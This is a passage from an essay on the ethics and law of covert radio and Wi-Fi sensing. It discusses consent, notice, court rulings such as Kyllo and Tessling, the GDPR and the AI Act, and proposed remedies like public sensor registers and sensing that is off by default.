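If only experience and consequences matter, the inverse panopticon is clearly better, since nobody feels watched and nobody changes what they do. On Benn's view, it may be worse. A prisoner in the panopticon knows he may be watched and can keep his secrets, whereas a protester who leaves her phone at home gives away what she was trying to hide. Secret observation also reveals more. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that known surveillance is of little help in judging people's character, because they may be conforming. An observer who wants to know what people do when they feel free therefore has a reason to watch them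 secretly.

One kind of panopticon can turn into the other. A person who reads that routers can recognise passers-by, but cannot tell which routers do, may begin to suspect them all. She is then in the same position as a prisoner in Bentham's panopticon, even if none of the routers she passes is recognising anyone.

### Does telling people trade one wrong for another?

According to a passage in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a European Court of Human Rights case, merely feeling constantly observed can seriously affect a person's mental and physical wellbeing, and make people ashamed of thoughts they would not express in public. This looks like an argument against disclosure. If a station announces its radar, it may give its passengers a new worry without giving them much of a choice, since they can't easily avoid the station.

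Tunick describes a case in which a husband secretly attached a satellite tracker to his estranged wife's car. When she began to suspect that someone was following her, she lost sleep, took other routes, went on leave from work and moved to a safe house. Most of this harm came from her suspicion, but the husband's wrong was tracking her, not failing to hide the tracker better. Defenders of notice can likewise argue that if people would be distressed to learn of a sensor, that is a reason to reconsider it, and that concealing it only removes their chance to object.

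Giving notice also affects the people who run the sensors. Marx argues that openness makes responsible behaviour more likely, because people know whom to hold accountable, and compares a supervisor who walks around behind the workers with one who monitors them secretly from a remote computer. Notice gives people something to act on, but Marx doesn't think it justifies everything. Telling people that you will search their rubbish would hardly make the search acceptable, and he calls an airport sign that treats boarding a plane as voluntary agreement to a search "disingenuous in the extreme".

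Some legitimate observation would fail if the subject knew of it. Macnish accepts this in a 2015 article for E-International Relations and proposes that the observer should instead declare the surveillance to an authority, as police do when they apply for a warrant. The subject is still deceived, which is Benn's objection, but someone other than the observer can decide whether the deception is justified. The proposal suits a detective with one suspect much better than a sensor that records everyone in a corridor, most of whom are not suspects.

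There is a trade-off between the burden of knowing about a sensor and the burden of not knowing, but the two are not equal. People who know can complain, organise or ask for its removal, even if they still have to walk past it, while people who don't know bear a risk that someone else has accepted for them.

### Marx's questions and Nissenbaum's norms

Marx's 1998 article lists 29 questions about the means of surveillance, the context of data collection and the use of the results, and notice is only one of the things they cover. The more of them an operator can answer well, the more likely the surveillance is to be ethical, though Marx does not say how to weigh the answers when they conflict. The table applies six of the questions to the eavesdropper outside the café and to an imagined care home that fits radar in bedrooms to detect falls, tells everyone about it and leaves it off for residents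 who decline.

| Question | Eavesdropper at a café | Fall detector in a care home |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cross a personal boundary without permission? | Yes | Not for residents who agreed, but visitors may not have |
| Are the results valid? | Perhaps for a few regulars, rarely for strangers | Depends on how many falls it misses |
| Do people know who collects the data, and why? | No | Yes, unless dementia prevents it |
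| Can they challenge the result? | No | Yes, by asking the staff |
| Would those responsible accept it for themselves? | Unlikely, since it works by deceiving people | Perhaps, in old age |
| Is there a less intrusive way? | Depends on the aim | An alarm pendant, if residents remember to press it |

The care home does much better, even though its sensor is more sensitive and is in a more private place. Marx stresses that whether a technology is acceptable depends mostly on the setting. A skier might gladly carry a tracking device in case of an avalanche but would not want a stranger to attach one to their car.

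The philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum (1998) argued that earlier theories had wrongly excluded or neglected privacy in public places. In 2004 she introduced *contextual integrity*, a theory of why settings matter. Every setting has norms about what information people may share, with whom and on what terms. A patient tells a doctor about an illness on the understanding that the doctor won't tell the patient's employer. A flow of information that breaks these norms violates privacy, even if the information was never secret.

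People in a street see one another briefly and mostly forget. Mrs Aremac respects that norm, but a system that recognises the same woman on Tuesday and Friday and reports it to a stranger changes both who learns about her and what they learn. Rumbold and Wilson discuss a similar case in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*. In 2014 Samaritans, a British and Irish charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline, launched an app that scanned public Twitter posts for signs of distress and alerted any of the writer's followers who had signed up. Anyone could read the posts, but the people who wrote them had not expected anyone to assess their mental health. Gait recognition similarly analyses a walk that anyone can see in a way the walker does not expect.

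The main difficulty for this theory is that norms can change. If every café recognised its passers-by, people might come to expect it, and the flow of information would no longer break a norm. Tunick recounts a sociologist's observation that Shetland islanders routinely watched their neighbours' farm work through pocket telescopes. Given that custom, they could not reasonably object to being watched this way, but they could still object to a neighbour who drilled a hole in their shed to look inside. Nor did eavesdropping in Nazi Germany become legitimate because it was widespread. Nissenbaum's answer is to compare the new practice with the old one and ask which better serves the values and purposes of the setting. Stahl's *Privacy in Public* makes this comparison for political life, and argues that surveillance even of deliberately public speech can undermine citizens' freedom to deliberate,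 and with it democratic self-government. A sensor that identifies people at demonstrations would be hard to defend on those grounds, however normal it became.

### When one person's consent exposes others

Even someone who knows she is being observed and agrees to it can consent only for herself. Marx gives the example of a recorded phone call, where the employee may have consented but the customer is only told. Marx also describes a TV clown who asked small children to hold the telephone up to the television, so that a signal could dial a number and give their details to a sweet company. The children did as he asked, but their consent was worthless.

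Radio sensing makes the problem worse because the person who agrees to it may never have any contact with the person observed. The Wi-Fi reports that reveal a passer-by come from the customers inside the café. They accepted the network's terms, but nobody asked the passer-by. A tenant who installs a motion sensor may also agree on behalf of guests, children and, through a thin wall, the neighbours.

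Other people's consent can also expose someone who refused. Suppose an office asks its 20 employees to enrol in a system that recognises them by radio, and 19 agree. When the system detects someone it doesn't recognise in the twentieth employee's usual corridor at her usual hour, that person is probably her. Her refusal makes her easier to pick out, and it protects her less as more of her colleagues agree. The people who run such a system therefore need a rule for handling data about people who haven't agreed, such as discarding it immediately.

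### Can anyone consent on behalf of a crowd?

One proposed substitute is hypothetical consent, which justifies an observation if the subjects *would* have agreed if asked. Doctors rely on this when they operate on an unconscious patient. It works there because nearly everyone wants to survive, the patient can't answer and the need is urgent. The argument is weaker for observing a passer-by, because she can answer and asking her is merely inconvenient.

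Her answer is also harder to predict. Even among the Karlsruhe volunteers, who had agreed to the experiment itself, about 8% refused to share their recordings with other scientists, so it isn't credible that everybody on a street would say yes. That claim is more credible for a sensor that counts people in a tunnel for fire safety and can't tell them apart. But then the argument depends on the sensor's small risk and large benefit, and the imagined agreement adds little. Marx suggests a more modest test, asking whether those responsible for the surveillance would agree to be its subjects under the same conditions. This doesn't establish consent, but it identifies operators who would exempt themselves.

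Collective consent is at least a real decision. One of Marx's questions is whether a tactic came out of public discussion, such as a city council debate about street cameras or talks between management and a union about monitoring at work. A public debate gives notice to many people at once and can set rules for the bystanders whom individual consent leaves out. Boston's residents obtained a privacy policy this way.

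But a vote doesn't bind people the way their own agreement does. The majority may accept sensors that will mostly watch a minority, and commuters, tourists and children have no vote. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two ways to justify surveillance without everyone's consent. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can appeal to the benefit to the whole community. Deontologists, who hold that some duties and rights apply even when violating them would bring good results, ask what each person has done to make it fair to watch them. Most people in a station have done nothing, so on the deontological view a council's approval is not enough for a system that identifies everyone, although it might be for one that only counts them.

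A public vote is better understood as authorisation, in Lever's sense. It can give a city the standing to install a sensor, on terms that the council has debated and can withdraw. People who voted against the sensor, or could not vote, haven't consented to it, and they need some way to challenge conclusions drawn about them from its data.

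## What does the law require when people cannot notice the sensor?

People who never agreed to a sensor can still challenge it in court or before a regulator if they find out about it and the law treats the sensing as an intrusion. The highest courts of the United States and Canada reached opposite conclusions in the two best-known rulings on whether remote sensing is an intrusion. In both cases, police had pointed thermal cameras at houses where someone was growing marijuana.

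### A warm garage roof in Oregon

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. The police usually need a warrant to search a home, but looking at a house from the street doesn't count as a search. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether looking at a house through a thermal camera counts as a search.

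At 3.20 a.m. on 16 January 1992, a federal agent and a colleague sat in a car and spent a few minutes scanning Danny Kyllo's home in Florence, Oregon, for heat. The scan showed that the garage roof and one wall were hotter than the rest of the building and much warmer than the neighbouring homes. The agent concluded that Kyllo was growing marijuana under powerful lamps. A judge issued a search warrant based on the scan, utility bills and tips from informants, and agents found more than 100 plants. Kyllo asked the courts to exclude the evidence because the agents had no warrant for the scan.

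American courts usually decide what counts as a search by asking whether the person expected privacy and whether society regards that expectation as reasonable. The test comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967), which involved a microphone on the outside of a phone booth. Writing for a five-justice majority in *Kyllo*, Justice Scalia acknowledged the common criticism that this test is circular, but he found a much older standard for the inside of a home. Police carry out a search if they use technology to learn something about the interior that they could otherwise have learned only by going in, at least if the device is "not in general public use".

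The majority rejected the government's argument that the camera had recorded only heat on the outside of the walls, noting that the microphone in *Katz* had also picked up only sound that reached the outside of the booth. It also rejected the argument that a blurry pattern of heat reveals nothing intimate. In a home, it replied, "all details are intimate details", and officers can't know before a scan whether it will reveal a closet light left on or the hour at which someone takes a bath. In a footnote, Scalia called the principle behind the ruling "otherwise-imperceptibility", meaning that it protects what police and fellow citizens could not have perceived unaided.

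Justice Stevens, writing for the four dissenters, thought there had been no search. He reasoned that heat leaving a house enters the public domain, as cooking smells do, and that a neighbour might notice snow melting faster on one part of a roof. The agents had measured the outside of the building and inferred the rest, and Stevens argued that an inference cannot be a search. Scalia answered that somebody has to interpret the signal from through-wall radar too. The exchange matters for radio sensing because a beamforming report is a list of angles, and everything it reveals about a person is an inference. On Stevens's reasoning, the police could argue that they had only collected signals and drawn inferences from them.

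Stevens was more persuasive in criticizing the phrase "general public use". The threat to privacy grows as a device becomes common, yet under the majority's test police may not need a warrant to use a common device, which Stevens called "somewhat perverse". He also doubted that thermal imagers were rare at the time, because the manufacturer had made close to a thousand of this model and several thousand of its predecessor, and anyone could rent one from half a dozen companies. The majority thought it obvious that thermal imaging was not yet routine and declined to reconsider the test.

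Thermal cameras that clip onto a phone have since made it harder to say that thermal imaging is not in general public use. A court could still protect Kyllo's garage, because the majority's phrase "at least where" left open whether the police may freely use a device once it is common. Wi-Fi sensing is harder to classify. Suppose an officer in the street records the beamforming reports from a house and works out from them that someone is pacing upstairs. The router and the officer's network card are in general public use, but the software that interprets the reports is not. The outcome could depend on which of them the court calls "the technology", and the software will also become common as motion-sensing routers spread.

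*Kyllo* also protects only homes, and only from the government. A woman walking past a café is in public, where the police may watch her. The ruling closest to her situation is *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's phone location records, even though others could have seen the person at each place. A long record of where a system recognised someone's walk reveals much the same information about their movements. But the majority called its decision narrow and said it did not call into question conventional tools such as security cameras.

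### Canada judges the information

In the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Tessling* (2004), the police had tips from two informants but little other evidence. Electricity records for Walter Tessling's property were normal, and officers who watched the house saw nothing unusual. In April 1999 they flew over it in an aircraft with a thermal camera, used the image to help obtain a warrant, and found a large quantity of marijuana and several guns. An appeal court in Ontario threw out the convictions because it considered the flight a search without a warrant. The seven judges of the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed.

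The Canadian judges accepted that a home deserves special protection, but thought the case also depended on what the police had learned from the camera. It could show that one part of the building was warm, but couldn't distinguish a bath from a lamp, so the image revealed nothing about Tessling's private life and couldn't have justified a warrant by itself. The judges knew this meant the police could take heat pictures of any home without asking anyone's permission. Justice Binnie, who wrote the judgment, quoted Stevens with approval.

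*Tessling* gives less protection than *Kyllo* against a crude sensor, but it may give more as sensors improve and spread. Binnie wrote that courts should judge a technology by its current capability and deal with improvements as they come. A radar that shows that someone is at home and breathing reveals much more than a warm patch on a wall, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the police may use one freely. Binnie also warned against reducing people's protection merely because they expect to be spied on. The Watergate conspirator Gordon Liddy testified that he turned up a portable radio to drown out private conversations because he feared hidden microphones. People who take such precautions keep their rights, because an expectation of privacy is "a normative rather than a descriptive standard". On this view, a sensor doesn't become acceptable just because it is widely sold.

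The drawback of *Tessling* is uncertainty. An officer outside a house knows under *Kyllo* that an unusual sensor requires a warrant, but under *Tessling* has to guess how a court will judge the information the sensor collects. The occupants learn the answer only if a case reaches court.

### A radar that detects breathing

The *Kyllo* majority wrote with radar in mind, mentioning a "Radar Flashlight", then under development, that was meant to detect people through interior walls. By 2014 the police had such devices. One of them, the RANGE-R, weighs less than 700 grams, and an officer uses it by holding it against a wall and pressing two buttons.

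The Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Denson* (2014) concerned a handheld radar that could detect "human breathing and movement" inside a house. Steven Denson had served time for armed robbery and stopped reporting to his probation officer. Officers with an arrest warrant traced him to a house in Wichita, Kansas, but they needed reason to believe he was home before they could enter. The radar indicated that somebody was inside. They went in, found him and some guns, and charged him with possessing them illegally.

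Judge Gorsuch, who now sits on the Supreme Court, wrote that the warrantless use of such a device "poses grave Fourth Amendment questions", but left them undecided. Denson accepted that the officers had found their other evidence without the radar, and the court considered that evidence enough. The electricity account was in his name, he had reported no recent earnings, it was 8.30 on a weekday morning, and the meter was spinning unusually fast.

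Officers who make an arrest in a home may look around quickly for anyone dangerous. Denson also argued that if the officers trusted the radar, they had no reason to look for a second person, because it had shown only one. Gorsuch agreed in principle that the government must accept the disadvantages of a questionable radar search as well as its benefits. But the court had no evidence about how far into the house the device could detect people, or whether it could tell one person from two, so Denson lost this point too. Although he knew about the radar and had a lawyer and a court, he couldn't contest what it had shown because he didn't know its limits.

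Under *Kyllo*, a court would very probably call this kind of scan a search. But the usual remedy in a criminal case is to exclude the evidence, which helps only people who are prosecuted. If officers hold a radar against the wrong door, detect nobody and leave, the residents have no trial in which to challenge the scan and will probably never learn of it.

### Article 13 or Article 14

European data protection law requires a sensor's operator to tell people they are being observed, whether or not the observation is an intrusion. The GDPR applies to most organisations that handle information about identifiable people, including people in the street. Private individuals are exempt for purely household activities, but in *Ryneš* (2014) the EU's Court of Justice refused that exemption to a homeowner whose security camera also filmed a public path. The police follow a separate directive, which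 lets them delay, limit or omit this information where an investigation requires it.

The GDPR contains two duties to inform. Article 13 applies when an operator collects data from the person concerned, and requires the operator to inform that person at the time. Article 14 applies when the data comes from another source. It gives the operator up to a month to inform people, and waives the duty if telling everyone would take disproportionate effort. An operator who scans thousands of strangers could nearly always claim this exemption, so it matters a great deal which article applies to people who are merely observed.

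The Court of Justice settled this question for body cameras in December 2025. *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport* (Pingen, 2026) describes the case. Ticket inspectors in Stockholm wore cameras that recorded images and sound throughout their shifts. The cameras overwrote the recordings after a short time unless an inspector saved them, which inspectors were supposed to do when they issued a fine or were threatened. Sweden's data protection authority fined the transport company 16 million kronor, including 4 million for not giving passengers enough information. The company argued that it had not collected the data *from* the passengers because they had not handed anything over, and an appeal court agreed.

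In *Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten v AB Storstockholms Lokaltrafik* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Article 13 of the GDPR applies to footage of passengers. The article applies because the data come from the passenger, who needn't do anything or even know about the recording. Pingen explains that the judges feared ruling otherwise would let operators collect data without telling anyone at the time, and so encourage hidden surveillance. According to the Court's *GDPR* (2025) press release, operators can put the most important information on a warning sign and the rest in an easily accessible place. The full information includes who is responsible, the purpose and legal basis, who receives the data, how long the operator keeps them, and the right to see and erase them.

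According to *Cameras just became a transparency problem*, a comment by the law firm E+H, the ruling means that camera operators can no longer plead disproportionate effort. The same reasoning should cover a thermal camera or a radar that a city points at a crowd. Someone who recognises people from Wi-Fi reports has a better counterargument, because the reports come from other people's phones and laptops. The eavesdropper could say that the data came from "another source" and that Article 14 applies. But the passer-by's own body produces the pattern that identifies her, and she would be just as unaware of the recording as the passengers the judges wanted to protect. A court that cared about hidden surveillance would probably reject the argument, although the ruling concerns only body cameras.

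### Objecting to a sensor that doesn't know your name

Article 21 of the GDPR gives people a right to object to the use of their data when an operator relies on a public task or on "legitimate interests", the legal ground a private company would most likely claim for a sensor that nobody agreed to. If a person objects on grounds relating to her own situation, the operator must stop using her data unless it can show compelling reasons that override her interests. The operator must draw her attention to this right no later than its first communication with her.

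The right to object is stronger than it sounds, because the operator bears the burden of justification, but it works poorly when people cannot perceive the sensor. A woman who doesn't know about a sensor won't object to it. If she does object, an operator who recognises bodies without knowing names has to work out which recordings are hers. The obvious way is to record her walk and search for it, but that enrols her in the system she wants to leave. An operator can avoid this by deleting everyone's recordings quickly, or by never computing anything that distinguishes one person from another, and her objection is a good reason to do either.

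The GDPR is stricter about identification itself. It treats biometric data used to identify someone uniquely as sensitive, and its definition of such data includes physical and behavioural characteristics. A shop that wants to recognise people by their walk would usually need explicit consent from each person, including passers-by.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

The European Union's AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2024, defines remote biometric identification by what the system does, whatever technology it uses. The European Commission's *Recital 17* describes an AI system that identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Another passage of the preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 15*, lists gait, posture, body shape and heart rate among the features that can identify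 someone. Recognising enrolled people from Wi-Fi signals therefore seems to fall within the definition, although neither passage mentions Wi-Fi. It is less clear whether the definition covers a system that only registers that the same unnamed woman has walked past again.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which also bans some subliminal techniques, forbids the police to use remote biometric identification in real time in public places, except to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or look for suspects in certain serious crimes. These uses require a national law that permits them and authorisation from a court or an independent authority, though in an emergency the police can start first and apply within 24 hours. The European Commission's *Recital 32* gives as one reason for the ban that real-time identification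 can make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from demonstrating. That reason applies better to a visible camera than to a hidden sensor, which discourages no one until people learn about it. The stronger reason for banning hidden identification is that demonstrators can't take it into account.

The ban also covers only the use of a real-time system, not its development or sale, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 28*, a law firm's summary of the official guidelines. It does not cover private operators, who are subject to the GDPR instead, or searches of stored recordings, which the Act treats as high-risk. Under the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 95*, those searches should be targeted and use a closed set of legally acquired "video footage". That wording does not seem to have been chosen with stored radio signals in mind.

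Article 50(3) creates a separate duty to inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation systems. The first kind infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, and the second assigns people to groups, such as age or gender. Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) require the operator to tell everyone exposed, including children, no later than the start of the exposure. The duty also applies when the analysis happens later, on a recording. One of the Commission's examples is a notice at every entrance to an exhibition room where a system sorts visitors by age. The notice need not explain why the system is used, though data protection law requires that explanation anyway. Systems that police may lawfully use to detect, prevent or investigate crime are exempt, subject to safeguards.

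The duty to inform people under Article 50(3) does not cover identification. It requires a shop to tell visitors if it estimates their ages from their walks, but not if it recognises each of them by their walk. It also covers a radar that infers anger from a passenger's pulse, but not one that only measures the pulse, because a pulse is neither an emotion nor an intention. The GDPR's general duty to inform people fills most of this gap when operators follow it.

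The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It left the original bans in force, and a European Commission note (2026) accompanying the guidelines confirms August 2026 as the start date for Article 50.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
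| Ban on real-time identification by police in public places | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for new remote identification systems, including human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| The same rules for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The last two dates leave a loophole. If a private company installs a gait recognition system before December 2027 and never significantly changes the design, the high-risk rules won't apply to it. A city that does the same has until August 2030 to comply. Both must still follow the GDPR, which the omnibus did not amend.

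### Does American law cover a walk?

The United States has no general federal law on biometric data, so protection from private operators depends on the state and how its law defines such data. Illinois passed the best-known statute, the Biometric Information Privacy Act, in 2008. It requires a company to inform people in writing and obtain a written release before it collects their biometric identifiers, which the Act lists as retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. A Texas law from 2009 has nearly the same list. Neither list includes gait. A Wi-Fi system that recognised palms might count as scanning hand geometry, but one that recognised people by their gait would not.

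California's Consumer Privacy Act covers physiological, biological and behavioural characteristics used to establish identity, including gait patterns. Washington's My Health My Data Act (2023) also names gait. Neither statute mentions radio, but both probably cover a radio recording of how someone walks, because it is another way of measuring gait.

| State law | Names gait? | Covers a radio recording of a walk? | Who can enforce it |
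|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | No | Probably not | Anyone affected |
| Texas | No | Probably not | State attorney general |
| California | Yes | Probably | State privacy agency and attorney general |
| Washington | Yes | Probably | Consumers and state attorney general |

The laws that cover gait aren't always the ones that let individuals sue. Illinois lets individuals sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), its supreme court allowed a mother to sue over her son's thumbprint, which a theme park had taken without the required notice and consent, although she claimed no further injury. Illinois therefore has a legal answer to the philosophers' dispute about whether secret observation wrongs someone it never harms. California's law covers gait but generally lets individuals sue only over data breaches. It also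 applies only to businesses that are above a certain size or trade heavily in data, which would exclude most cafés. None of the four laws binds the police.

### Suing over something you can't prove

A person who suspects secret surveillance by the state usually has no evidence of it. A US federal court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has *standing*, meaning an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights workers challenged a law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. They regularly spoke to the kind of people the government was likely to target, and some had begun flying abroad to talk to them in person.

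By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that they had no standing, because the injury they feared was not "certainly impending". Justice Alito, for the majority, set out what would have to happen:

1. The government decides to target the plaintiffs' foreign contacts.
2. It uses this law rather than some other power.
3. The special court that supervises such surveillance approves.
4. The interception succeeds.
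5. The plaintiffs are parties to the conversations it captures.

The majority considered this chain too speculative and said the plaintiffs had imposed the travel costs on themselves. Justice Breyer, writing for the dissenters, thought the government had very likely intercepted at least some of the plaintiffs' conversations. The required near-certainty is especially hard to prove here, because only the government knows whether each step has happened.

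The European Court of Human Rights, whose jurisdiction now covers 46 states, had taken a different approach 35 years earlier. In *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), five German lawyers, including a judge and a prosecutor, challenged a law that let the state open letters and listen to phone calls in secret. They had no evidence that the state had done this to them. The judges heard the case anyway, because otherwise a state could escape review by keeping its surveillance secret. They reasoned that the mere existence of such a law threatens everyone it could apply to. The lawyers lost, because the judges accepted that Germany needed some secret surveillance and found that a parliamentary board and an independent commission supervised it adequately.

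Russian law required phone networks to install equipment that gave the security services direct access to calls. Roman Zakharov, the editor-in-chief of a Russian publishing company, challenged this, but Russian courts rejected his complaint because he couldn't prove that anyone had intercepted his calls. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for him and set out when someone can challenge secret surveillance without such proof. The court first asks whether the law could affect the applicant, either because he belongs to a targeted group or because the law covers everyone who uses a service. It then looks at the remedies in his own country. If these are ineffective, the existence of the law is enough for him to bring a challenge. If they are effective, he must show that something about his own situation puts him at risk of surveillance. The court found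 that Zakharov met this test and that Russia, which left the court's treaty system in 2022, had inadequate safeguards.

These cases concern phones and letters, but the right behind them covers private life in general. In *Uzun v. Germany* (2010), the same court held that the police had interfered with Uzun's private life by tracking him through a satellite receiver hidden in his companion's car, although it found the interference justified. A device that belonged to someone else exposed Uzun's movements, just as other people's phones can expose a passer-by's. The approach in *Zakharov* should therefore suit a law that let the police recognise people by radio, since such a law would affect everyone within range.

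A drawback of the European approach is that judges who rule on a system in the abstract must assume things about its use that a real case would have shown them, and they may approve safeguards that fail in practice. The American rule limits judges to concrete disputes, so in this field they may never have a case to decide.

### Notice after the event

Notice after the event can provide the missing evidence. If the police must eventually tell a person that they observed her, she can sue knowing that it happened, and the surveillance stays secret only as long as the investigation requires. Under the US federal wiretap statute, a judge must have notice served on the people named in a wiretap order within 90 days after the surveillance ends, but can postpone it for good cause. The notice includes the dates and whether the police intercepted anything.

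The European judges don't require notice in every case, since it could reveal methods or warn associates who are still under investigation. In *Zakharov* they said the state should inform people as soon as it can without defeating the purpose of the surveillance. A country can instead let anyone who suspects surveillance complain to a body that has access to the secret files. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal accepts such complaints. Russia offered neither, and people there generally learned of an interception only if prosecutors used it against them.

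The majority in *Clapper* also relied on the government's duty to notify people before using intercepted material against them in court, which would allow them to challenge the law. But prosecutors had not been telling defendants when evidence was derived from this programme. The Justice Department changed its practice after the ruling and sent the first such notice in October 2013.

Notifying people after radio sensing works for a household but not for a crowd. If the police point a radar at a house under a warrant, they know the address and can write to it. If they record everyone who walks through a station, they would have to identify each person to notify them. For crowds, the nearest equivalent is a public report giving the place, the dates, the kind of sensor and how many people it recorded, which would at least let people work out whether they had been there.

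### What a person observed by radio can do

Suppose the woman who left her phone at home later suspects that the police scanned her flat with a radar. In the United States, *Kyllo* gives her the strongest rule, but a federal court will not apply it on suspicion alone. A Canadian court would examine what the radar could reveal, which probably helps her, because breathing and movement show more about her life than a warm wall does. In a country bound by the European human rights treaty, she could challenge the law that permits such scans even if she could not prove that anyone had scanned her, unless that country already offered an effective way to complain. She might still lose because the law contained adequate safeguards.

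The Fourth Amendment and the Canadian Charter restrict governments, so they don't help the woman if the observer is a private eavesdropper near the café. The federal wiretap statute doesn't seem to help her either, because it protects the *contents* of communications. A beamforming report contains technical angles rather than anyone's message, and she wasn't a party to the exchange. In *Joffe v. Google* (2013), by contrast, a US appeal court allowed people to sue over messages that Google's Street View cars had collected from unencrypted home networks. Illinois's biometric law probably doesn't cover her walk. A California law does, but the eavesdropper is probably too small to fall under it.

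European law is on her side in nearly every respect. The eavesdropper should have told her about the recording and obtained her explicit consent to identify her, though someone who set out to avoid notice is unlikely to have done either. Unlike an American, she doesn't have to bring a case herself. She can complain free of charge to a data protection authority, which can demand information, inspect equipment, and investigate even when nobody has complained. The Stockholm case began with an investigation by the authority, and that route is better suited to a sensor nobody can perceive because it doesn't depend on someone noticing it. But the authority still has to know where to look, and an antenna that only listens emits no signal for an inspector to find.

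## What can stand in for a person's own ability to notice and refuse?

No single remedy lets people notice, understand, refuse and contest a sensor they cannot perceive. Signs and public registers can help people notice and understand it, but only if the operator is willing to use them. Changing the radio signal can protect people from an eavesdropper, but it doesn't inform them about the sensing or give them a choice about it. Public inspectors can refuse or contest a sensor on everyone's behalf if they know it exists.

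| Remedy | Notice | Understand | Refuse | Contest | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible device | If people look | Rarely | Only by avoiding the place | Only if they can find the owner | Operator |
| Sign | If people read it | Partly | Only by avoiding the place | Yes, if it names the operator | Operator |
| Live public register | If people check it | Yes, if it lists the inferences | Only by planning a route | Yes | Operator, and whoever runs the register |
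| Encrypted or altered signals | No | No | Automatic for everyone nearby | No | Makers and owners of the equipment |
| Sensor detector | Some sensors, but not silent receivers | No | Sometimes | Rarely | Maker of the detector |
| Public inspection | The inspector does | The inspector does | The inspector can stop the sensing | Yes, by complaining | The inspector |

### Signs and registers

A labelled radar on a pole at least shows that somebody is measuring something, and a sign naming the operator gives people someone to complain to. But few people read signs, and those who do must trust the operator's description, because a radar looks the same whether its software counts people or recognises them.

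A public register lets residents, journalists and campaigners look up sensors. Since December 2021, Amsterdam has required organisations to report the sensors they place in public space, and it publishes them on a map. Few people check a map before they cross a square, so a register is worse than a sign at helping people notice a sensor, but it is better at helping them contest one because a single reader can alert thousands of others.

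Signs are harder to use when mobile networks do the sensing, because a 6G base station could aim a beam at one street corner and a minute later at another. People reading a sign on the mast would learn only that the station sometimes senses somewhere nearby.

### Sensing that is off by default

Sedrati (2026), in *Unconsented Sensing*, proposes rules for 6G that would protect passers-by without requiring them to do anything. European data protection law lets operators collect only the data that a stated purpose requires. A network that senses all the time has no such purpose for most of what it collects. In Sedrati's view it breaks the law at the moment of sensing, and anonymising the data afterwards does not repair that. The proposal has three parts:

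1. Base stations keep their sensing function off. An authenticated request with a legally cleared purpose can switch it on in a small area, for example to find people in a collapsed building or to measure traffic under a city mandate. It goes off again when the task is done.
2. Whenever a station starts sensing, it reports this to a live public map, which shows the zone, the inferences the software draws and the legal basis.
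3. Operators test their models for accuracy, bias and robustness before using them, in test facilities set up for regulation, and keep monitoring them afterwards. Without such tests, a model might systematically fail to detect children or wheelchair users.

Keeping sensing off protects a passer-by best, because it works even if she never hears of the map. The map doesn't let her refuse sensing, since she can only walk around an active zone. Police would also want to leave some zones off the map, because a live map would warn suspects, and then people could no longer rely on it to know that a street is free of sensing.

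Sedrati acknowledges several practical obstacles. The map relies on cities having shared digital models of their streets, which Sedrati describes as largely theoretical or highly fragmented. Until such models are in place, operators would publish their own dashboards, and the public would have to trust them. Handling every request to switch sensing on would add a lot of administrative work, and continuous audits may need more computing power than the equipment near base stations has. Outsiders also have no established way to verify that sensing is off. Sedrati suggests zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that could let an operator prove this without revealing how its network is configured, but lists them as future research.

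Günlü, Tomasin and colleagues (2026), in *ISAC Privacy*, say that a network needs the owner's explicit consent to use a phone as a sensor. For sensing in public places, they recommend consent or authorisation from public bodies, where possible. This gives the phone's owner a choice, but not the people her phone helps to sense. Data collected with permission for one purpose can also be used for another. In one of their examples, phones collect data to detect pedestrians at a crossing, and a company later uses it to estimate how busy the streets near a shopping mall are. They list ownership of data about bystanders, withdrawal of permission and auditing by third parties as open problems.

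### Can Wi-Fi encrypt what it reveals?

These rules bind operators, but an eavesdropper will ignore them. The remaining defense against someone who only listens is to make the signals less revealing. Encryption protects messages, but *Sensing-Secure ISAC* (Han, Meng and Masouros, 2025) points out that sensing has no data link to encrypt. A body alters the wave after it leaves the antenna, and anyone in range can receive the altered wave.

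Wi-Fi's beamforming reports are an exception because they are messages, which can be encrypted. Encryption would keep out anyone without the network's credentials, but not the café's owner, and it might not keep out a customer if the password is on the menu. An eavesdropper could also fall back on CSI, though that is harder to record. Todt and colleagues note that encrypting the reports would require a change to the Wi-Fi standard and could make some devices incompatible.

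Todt and colleagues also found problems with the other obvious defences. Noise added to the training signals might not survive the compression that produces the reports, and inaccurate reports could misdirect the beam and lose packets. Asking devices for fewer reports barely helps. They see no "straightforward path" to a defence, and say that the 802.11bf standard should add effective protection or abandon beamforming. Some routers already let their owners turn beamforming off, though this weakens reception. A passer-by can't change that setting, and the owner has little reason to change it for her.

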